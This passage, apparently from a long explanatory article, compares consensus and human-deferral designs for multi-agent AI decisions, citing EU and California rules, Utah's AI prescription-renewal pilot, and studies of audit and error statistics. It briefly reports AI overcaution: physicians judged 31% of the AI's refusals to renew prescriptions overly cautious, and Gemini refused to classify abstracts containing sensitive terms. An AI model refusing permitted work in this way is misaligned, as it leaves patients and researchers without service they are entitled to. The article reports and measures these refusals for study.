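The EU's Digital Services Act covers the removal of posts by online platforms. Platform moderation isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, and a single removal may not affect the author significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must give the author a statement of reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. Larger platforms must also offer an internal complaint procedure supervised by qualified staff, and they may not decide complaints solely by automated means. These platforms can therefore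 use a consensus design for the first decision, but they need people for complaints.

### Two California rules

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. An insurer can let a panel of AI agents approve a scan by a 5–0 vote, but must send a denial to a professional even if the panel is unanimous. This one-sided escalation makes sense because a wrongful denial can do lasting harm to a patient, while a wrongful approval mostly costs money.

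California's privacy regulator has gone further in defining human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing apply to businesses from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" wouldn't meet these requirements, which are close to the premises on authority and information.

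### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has been testing many of these ideas on real patients. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic use a multi-agent AI system to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

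Fixed rules, rather than a vote, determine when the system escalates. The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label, and the system checks a prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician. Otherwise, it asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms and other drugs. It also sends the case to a physician if it finds conflicting information, signs of a drug-related problem or complexity above a set level. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. A second pilot, run by the company Legion Health, has even simpler triggers. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its system must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

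Human review of Doctronic's renewals decreases in phases. Under the original terms, physicians checked the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5–10%. The office later required 250 renewals for each group of drugs before that group could advance. This is an improvement because 250 renewals in total might include very few for a riskier drug. But even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could be about 1.2%.

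The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill needs clinical judgment. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal before it went out. This was a good answer for the first phase, but the board objected mainly to the later phases.

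Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. When the AI wouldn't renew a prescription, physicians considered the decision overly cautious 31% of the time. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 22 recommended renewals that neither physician supported and 87 escalations that physicians considered unnecessary.

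These physicians work with Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement can't reveal a relevant fact that the AI never asked about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The state has also begun an independent review. An earlier update, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, though outside testers had found weaknesses under deliberate attack.

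Liability is less settled than the escalation rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every prescription is issued under the licence of a physician who is the prescriber of record, and that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. But in the signed agreement, the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce several conduct rules against a provider who is only the "named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. These positions are hard to reconcile unless a later amendment removed the waiver.

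A physician in that position satisfies only the premise about a named person. The waiver spares them professional discipline for decisions they didn't make, which is fair, but it also means the name on the prescription protects the patient less than it seems to.

Patients keep their right to sue. The office requires companies to carry insurance for AI-related harm or set aside their own funds, and it forbids broad disclaimers of liability in their terms of use. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI. It is unclear whether the company would be liable in the same way as a doctor who signs a renewal. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled this, mostly because no one has brought them the question. The American College of Physicians opposes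 letting AI approve renewals unless a physician reviews them and is accountable at the time.

Utah is nonetheless expanding the programme. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). The office has added a useful safeguard for newer pilots that also diagnose and treat, such as one for acne. If a severe adverse event occurs, it must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians must resume reviewing every case.

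### The record for each case

These disputes can't be settled reliably without a good record. The operator should save the case as the agents saw it, the policy wording in force that day, and the following items.

| Item | Dispute it helps settle |
|---|---|
| Model versions, prompts and settings | Did a supplier's update or the operator's own change cause the mistake? |
| First answers, before discussion | Did the agents reach the answer separately, or did some go along with others? |
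| Reasons from the agents and the reviewer | Did anyone consider the point that the person is now raising? Did the reviewer copy a reason? |
| Vote | Did the system follow its own voting rule? |
| Threshold at that moment | Should the case have gone to a person? Did a full queue keep it from one? |
| Reviewer | Who decided, and did they have the right training, language and authority? |
| Time taken, including time in the queue | Did the reviewer have a real chance to judge? Did the delay itself do harm? |
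| Outcome, including any appeal | Was the decision right in the end, and does anyone owe a remedy? |

Operators need to save the agents' answers as well as the model's version number, because suppliers retire old models and the operator may be unable to run the case again. The answers take up little space. If five agents each write 300 tokens per case, at about four bytes per token, a million cases a day need about 6 gigabytes of storage per day.

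The written reasons should be interpreted carefully in a dispute because they show what the agents and the reviewer wrote but don't establish what produced their answers. The time taken can also mislead, since an obvious case needs only a few seconds.

When its duties for high-risk systems take effect, the AI Act will require these systems to log events automatically and the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified each match. The Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to give users at least six months to complain, so moderation records should be kept for longer than that, at least until any complaint is resolved. Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires it to log every decision point and to report each month how often physicians agreed with the AI on approvals and on denials.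 Reporting the two rates separately is sensible because a single average could hide many wrong denials.

Records like these contain sensitive information about the people in the cases and about the reviewers. The operator should limit access, replace reviewers' names with codes and store the names separately, and delete records once the period for disputes has passed. It should also tell reviewers how it will use their timings, since those who worry about being timed may leave easy cases open to look careful.

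Suppose the person who wrote the post about "these people" appeals. The record shows that the vote for removal was 3–2, below the 0.8 threshold, so the system was right to escalate. It also shows that the moderator removed the post after nine seconds without opening the thread. If her colleagues usually open the thread and spend a minute on such posts, the operator should talk to her. If they all take nine seconds, the operator should look at the quota and at whoever set it.

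## Testing both designs on the same cases

An operator can also use the records that settle a dispute over one post to find out which design works better on a whole caseload. The agents need to vote only once on each case, because the operator can work out from their votes what each design would have done. If the consensus design decides by simple majority, the two designs differ only on cases where the agents disagree.

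### Running the comparison

The test has four steps:

1. Draw cases at random from the ordinary caseload and have experts label them.
2. Ask each agent for its answer separately, and save the answers before any discussion starts.
3. Apply the consensus rule to every case. Then apply the deferral rule to the same cases, and give the escalated ones to the people who would review them in practice, with their usual screen and time limit.
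4. For each design, count the errors, the reviews and the delay, and calculate the total cost.

The saved answers let the operator try other thresholds and voting rules without calling the models again. A debate has to be run separately, starting from the same first answers. The comparison should also include the best single agent, which may do as well as the vote and costs much less.

The test cases should be new to the system. In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) had three models decide which papers might be relevant to a literature review. They revised the prompt 22 times on a sample of 471 abstracts. When all three models agreed, their answer differed from the human decision on 1.2% of abstracts in that sample and on 2.5% of new ones. Some of the increase may come from the labelling,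 because three people settled the labels for the first set and only one person labelled the second.

The experts who label the cases shouldn't also be the reviewers under test, because reviewers graded against their own labels would score 100% by definition. Real reviewers make many mistakes. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and models on 1,131 abstracts. The lead reviewer kept 82.9% of the studies that turned out to be eligible, and a team of four trained assistants kept 82.3%. Each missed about a sixth of the eligible studies, and a test that assumed perfect reviewers would have hidden those errors.

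The comparison should report delay separately for escalated cases. If 85% of cases take ten seconds and 15% wait six hours, the average is about 54 minutes, which is far from the actual delay in any case.

### Error against coverage

A test at one threshold gives one error rate and one level of coverage. To compare thresholds, the operator sorts the cases by agreement or confidence, accepts more and more of them, and plots the error rate at each step.

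*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives three points on such a curve for a single model. Over all 1,218 test prompts, 7.3% of its answers were wrong. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 2.6% were wrong, and among the top 35%, none were. The least confident fifth (243 answers) contained 64 of the 89 errors, so a perfect reviewer who checked only those answers would have caught 72% of the errors. A panel of five agents answering yes or no gives a much coarser curve, with one point for each possible split.

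*Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves a simple relation between these numbers:

Error rate among accepted answers = overall error rate × share of errors not sent to review / coverage

In the example, that is 7.3% × 0.28 / 0.80 = 2.6%. At a fixed coverage, the error rate among accepted answers therefore follows from the share of errors caught, so a vendor who presents both as evidence is counting the same result twice.

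Accuracy on accepted cases is a poor way to compare systems, because a system can raise it by escalating more cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two error rates. Selective risk is the fraction of accepted cases that the system gets wrong, and generalised risk is the fraction of all cases that it accepts and gets wrong.

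The error rate among accepted answers and the rate of accepted errors across all questions can rank systems in opposite orders. When Liu's four-model panel was unanimous, it was wrong on 23.1% of GPQA science questions and 7.5% of olympiad maths problems, so it looks three times as risky on GPQA. But it accepted answers to only 13% of the GPQA questions, compared with 53% of the olympiad problems, so it let through errors on a smaller share of all GPQA questions (3.0%) than of all olympiad problems (4.0%).

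Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for telling someone, such as a patient, how far to trust an answer the system has accepted. To compare systems, they average the generalised risk over all thresholds, which changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. Neither rate includes the reviewers' time or mistakes, so the operator has to add both.

Hilkenmeier and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared a majority vote with accepting only unanimous answers. The majority vote was right on 95% of their 471 abstracts. Unanimous answers covered only 402 of the abstracts and were right on 99% of those. But a majority vote gives the same answers on those 402, so it was also right on 99% of them. The apparent improvement comes entirely from leaving out the 69 difficult abstracts that had no unanimous answer. Whether deferral helps depends on how well people decide those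 69.

### A comparison for 10,000 cases

Liu's results allow a full comparison, with two substitutions. Benchmark questions stand in for a real caseload, and the reviewers are imaginary people who are right 95% of the time. On 10,000 cases like those in MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems:

- The consensus design is right on 95.6% and makes 440 errors.
- The deferral design accepts the 85% of answers that are unanimous. These are right 99.5% of the time, so about 43 errors get through.
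- The other 1,500 cases go to reviewers, who get 75 wrong.

Deferral leaves about 118 errors instead of 440. It uses 1,500 reviews to prevent 322 errors, about 4.7 per error, so it is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than 4.7 reviews.

The table shows the same calculation for GPQA and HumanEval+. HumanEval+ is a set of short programming tasks, and two models "agree" on a task if their programs give the same outputs for the same inputs.

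| Per 10,000 cases | MATH-500 | GPQA | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, consensus | 440 | 6,310 | 915 |
| Reviews, deferral | 1,500 | 8,690 | 1,037 |
| Unanimous errors accepted | 43 | 303 | 427 |
| Reviewers' errors | 75 | 434 | 52 |
| Total errors, deferral | 118 | 737 | 479 |
| Reviews per error prevented | 4.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Deferral appears to need few reviews per error prevented on GPQA, but mostly because the panel is so bad at these questions, and people do nearly all the work. Reviewing the unanimous cases too would take 1,310 more reviews and prevent 237 more errors, or about 5.5 reviews per error. If preventing an error is worth more than 5.5 reviews, the operator should drop the panel and send everything to people. The assumption that reviewers are 95% accurate is also generous for graduate-level science. If they were right on only 70% of the questions, they would do worse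 than the unanimous answers, which were right 77% of the time.

The MATH-500 result also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. The panel's majority is already right on 73.5% of the 1,500 cases where the panel split. Reviewers who are right on 75% of them would prevent only about 22 errors, or one for every 67 reviews. If preventing an error is worth 25 reviews, as before, deferral is worthwhile only if reviewers are right on more than 77.5% of the split cases.

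The number of reviews needed to prevent an error, 4.7 on average, also varies widely with how the models split. Escalating only the cases where fewer than three of the four models agree takes 580 reviews and leaves 170 errors, at about 2.2 reviews per error prevented. Escalating the 920 cases with a 3–1 vote as well prevents only 53 more errors, at about 17 reviews each. If preventing an error is worth ten reviews, the best design lets the panel settle the 3–1 votes and sends only the cases with less agreement to people.

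The estimate of 43 unanimous errors in 10,000 cases is scaled up from only two mistakes in 425 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 144. This uncertainty hardly affects the choice between the designs, since both make these errors, but it matters a lot to anyone who needs to know the total.

### Auditing the cases on which the agents agree

Once a system is running, the operator can find unanimous errors only by checking a random sample of the accepted cases. If a share p of the accepted cases is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. So if the operator checks 300 cases and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

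Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives nearly the same limit, so 60 clean checks show that the error rate is below 5%, and about 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts agreed with the model on all 24 randomly chosen items they checked. That result is compatible with an error rate of almost 12%.

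Finding errors raises the upper limit on the error rate. One error in 300 checks puts the limit at about 1.6%, and three put it at 2.6%. Auditors also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of wrong answers, 300 checks that find no errors put the limit at 1.25%, not 1%. Auditors should write down their own answer before they see the panel's, for the same reasons that reviewers should.

The operator needs to weight each group's audit results by its share of all cases before combining them. Suppose auditors check 300 unanimous and 300 split answers on the MATH-500 cases and find error rates of 0.5% and 26.5%. The plain average is 13.5%, but unanimous cases make up 85% of the total, so the overall error rate is 0.85 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 26.5% = 4.4%.

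*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits that grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence. With 200 labels, the estimate of overall accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when the labels were spread in proportion to group size, and by 4.6 points when they were split equally among the groups. Extra labels from a small group still help to measure that group's own error rate.

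They also tested whether a second model could do the auditing, with people checking only the auditor. This would have required fewer human labels in only 6 of 56 model pairings on one benchmark, and in none on another. When most answers are right, an AI judge that approves nearly everything can look accurate even though it catches few of the wrong ones.

Operators can also use a reliable estimate of the remaining errors to decide when to stop reviewing. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested this on patients' treatment histories. With a calibrated confidence score, the actual error rate among unreviewed patients fell to 5% after people had reviewed 42% of all patients, and the estimated rate reached 5% after they had reviewed 56%. With the model's own stated confidence, the estimated rate stayed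 above 5% until people had reviewed 84% of patients, 21 percentage points after the actual rate had reached 5%.

### Checking for drift after an update

A test result applies only to the model versions tested. A supplier can change a hosted model's weights, safety filters or servers without telling customers, as Zabaleta and Lin (2026) point out in *SciLitBench*. An operator should therefore keep a fixed set of labelled cases and rerun it on a schedule and after every announced update.

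Some of a model's answers will change between runs even if nothing else has. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice on the same 1,131 abstracts with the same instructions. The runs found 82.6% and 82.9% of the eligible studies but disagreed on 94 abstracts, 29 of them eligible. The operator needs to measure this variation before the update, then compare individual cases as well as averages.

Suppose an update changes the panel's answers on 40 of a fixed set of 500 yes-or-no cases, with 25 going from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the operator should test more cases before concluding anything. If 30 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

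Some warning signs can be spotted without labels, including refusals and a jump in the share of unanimous cases or in how often one agent votes to remove posts. In the study by Hilkenmeier and colleagues, Gemini refused to classify 15 abstracts containing terms such as "child trafficking". If a system ignores refusals, the remaining agents decide those cases, so escalating them is safer.

Models can agree more after an update without becoming more accurate. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) compared eight newer models with seven older ones. The average score rose only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though models agreed strongly with each other. After an update, the operator should restart the count of clean audits.

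A fixed set can't reveal changes in the caseload, such as new slang, so fresh random audits have to continue alongside it. The results also depend on which human decision is used as the label. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o screened papers for a literature review that researchers kept updating. It kept 91% of the papers that human screeners kept in the initial round, all of them in the first update and 58% in the second. By then it had become stricter than the human screeners, but it never excluded a paper that people included after reading it in full.

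### A test on accounting rules

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel of models on deciding whether a passage in a company's accounts meets an international accounting rule, a job that auditors do by hand. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 20,000 pairs of rule and passage as "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". The models disagreed on 8,839 pairs, and human analysts settled all but two of those.

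| Method | Correct on the split pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 18.3% |
| Majority vote | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 73.7% |
| Trained combiner | 82.4% |

The vote did worse than two of its three members because GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 95.5% of these pairs. Gemini only matched the score a system would get by always answering "not applicable", which the analysts chose for 73.9% of the pairs.

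The combiner is a separate model that takes the rule, the passage and the three models' stated probabilities as input. It learns from the analysts' labels which model to trust on which content. Once trained, it would make about 1,560 errors on these pairs without any reviews, compared with about 3,170 for the vote. An operator with several thousand labelled splits should therefore test a combiner before assuming that every split needs a person. However, the combiner has to be retrained whenever the panel changes.

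It is unclear whether the analysts would do better than the combiner. On the 161 pairs that all three analysts labelled, two analysts agreed 65.8% of the time on average. When two analysts disagree, at least one is wrong, so the analysts' average accuracy on these 161 pairs was at most 83%. These pairs were harder than most because they included nearly all the pairs on which the models gave three different answers. For most of the other pairs, one analyst's decision is the reference label, so the benchmark can't measure that analyst's mistakes.

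No person checked any of the 11,161 unanimous pairs. Both designs make 223 further errors if 2% of those pairs are labeled wrong, and 2,232 if 20% are. When Akasukpe and colleagues used 5,000 human labels to calibrate the three models, the combined score fell from 0.67 to 0.51, because every label came from a hard case and none from a unanimous pair. They conclude that they would have needed a random sample from all levels of agreement. Checking 300 unanimous pairs would have added only about 3% to the analysts' work.

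### Tests on literature screening

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question. Screeners read thousands of titles and abstracts and discard the clearly irrelevant ones. Missing a relevant study is usually worse than reading an irrelevant one, so researchers report both recall (the share of relevant studies that the screening keeps) and how much reading the screening saves.

Hilkenmeier and colleagues let their panel decide when all three models agreed, which happened on 81% of the abstracts outside the calibration sample. People screened the rest. By their count, this reduced 5,028 human decisions to 1,458, a saving of 71%. They counted only two people screening the calibration sample, but three did, and including the third lowers the saving to 62%. One reviewer later checked all the agreed abstracts and found that the panel had wrongly discarded two relevant papers and kept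 235. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so a current panel might do better.

They also propose a sensible stopping rule. If unanimous answers don't match human decisions closely enough on the calibration sample, the team goes back to screening by hand. One of the six datasets they analysed would have failed this check.

Zabaleta and Lin used a one-sided design, in which a person checked a paper only if enough of their open models voted to include it. The system discarded the rest. On a labelled test sample, the most cautious setting found every relevant paper and cut the reading by about 90%. A looser setting kept at least 98% of the relevant papers and cut the reading by 93.7%.

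They then applied the cautious setting to 40,981 new records and checked 500 of the 36,816 that it discarded. Two (0.4%) were relevant, which implies about 147 missed papers among all the discarded records, with a 95% interval from about 18 to 530. People confirmed 1,767 relevant papers among those the system kept, so its recall on the new records was probably about 92% rather than 100%. The original test included at most 52 relevant papers, too few to reveal a miss rate of several per cent.

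The published counts in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) allow a rough comparison of the two designs. Gemini, Llama and Qwen each screened the same 10,819 records from five reviews, of which 181 were relevant. Gemini missed 2 relevant records, Llama 5 and Qwen 33. A majority vote could have missed up to 7. If the system had discarded only records that all three models rejected, and a person had checked the rest, the models would have missed at most 1, and the person would have read no more than 18% of the records. Gemini alone came close to that recall with fewer records to read, so the extra agents added little here.

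The mix of people and models matters as well. In the study by Figalová and colleagues, keeping every abstract that either of two screeners wanted gave these results:

| Pair of screeners | Eligible studies found | Abstracts kept for full reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer and team of assistants | 98.1% | 57.2% |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 97.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 run twice | 87.3% | 48.5% |

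Pairing the lead reviewer with GPT-5.4 worked almost as well as pairing them with the human team. It also saved much of the second reader's time, since people took 1.0 to 1.4 minutes per abstract. The second run of the same model added far less because it repeated most of the first run's mistakes.

These savings may not carry over to another topic. Huotala and colleagues found that performance differed more between literature reviews than between models. They cite an earlier study in which the work saved ranged from 33% to 93%.

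### What each design could not detect

When a consensus design screens papers by vote, nothing alerts people to a wrongly excluded paper. No person has read the paper, so nobody appeals its exclusion the way an author can appeal the removal of a post. The saved votes would at least show which exclusions were close, if someone looked at them.

A deferral design misses the papers that every agent rejects. Different models catch some of each other's misreadings of the inclusion criteria, but *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that other misreadings persist across all the models.

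Adding people doesn't completely solve this. Figalová and colleagues read a paper in full if either of two human screenings or either of two model runs kept it. All four screenings rejected 209 abstracts, so nobody learned whether those papers were eligible, and the recall figures exclude them. A later model run kept 13 of the 209. The researchers rechecked those 13 and couldn't rule out two without reading the full papers.
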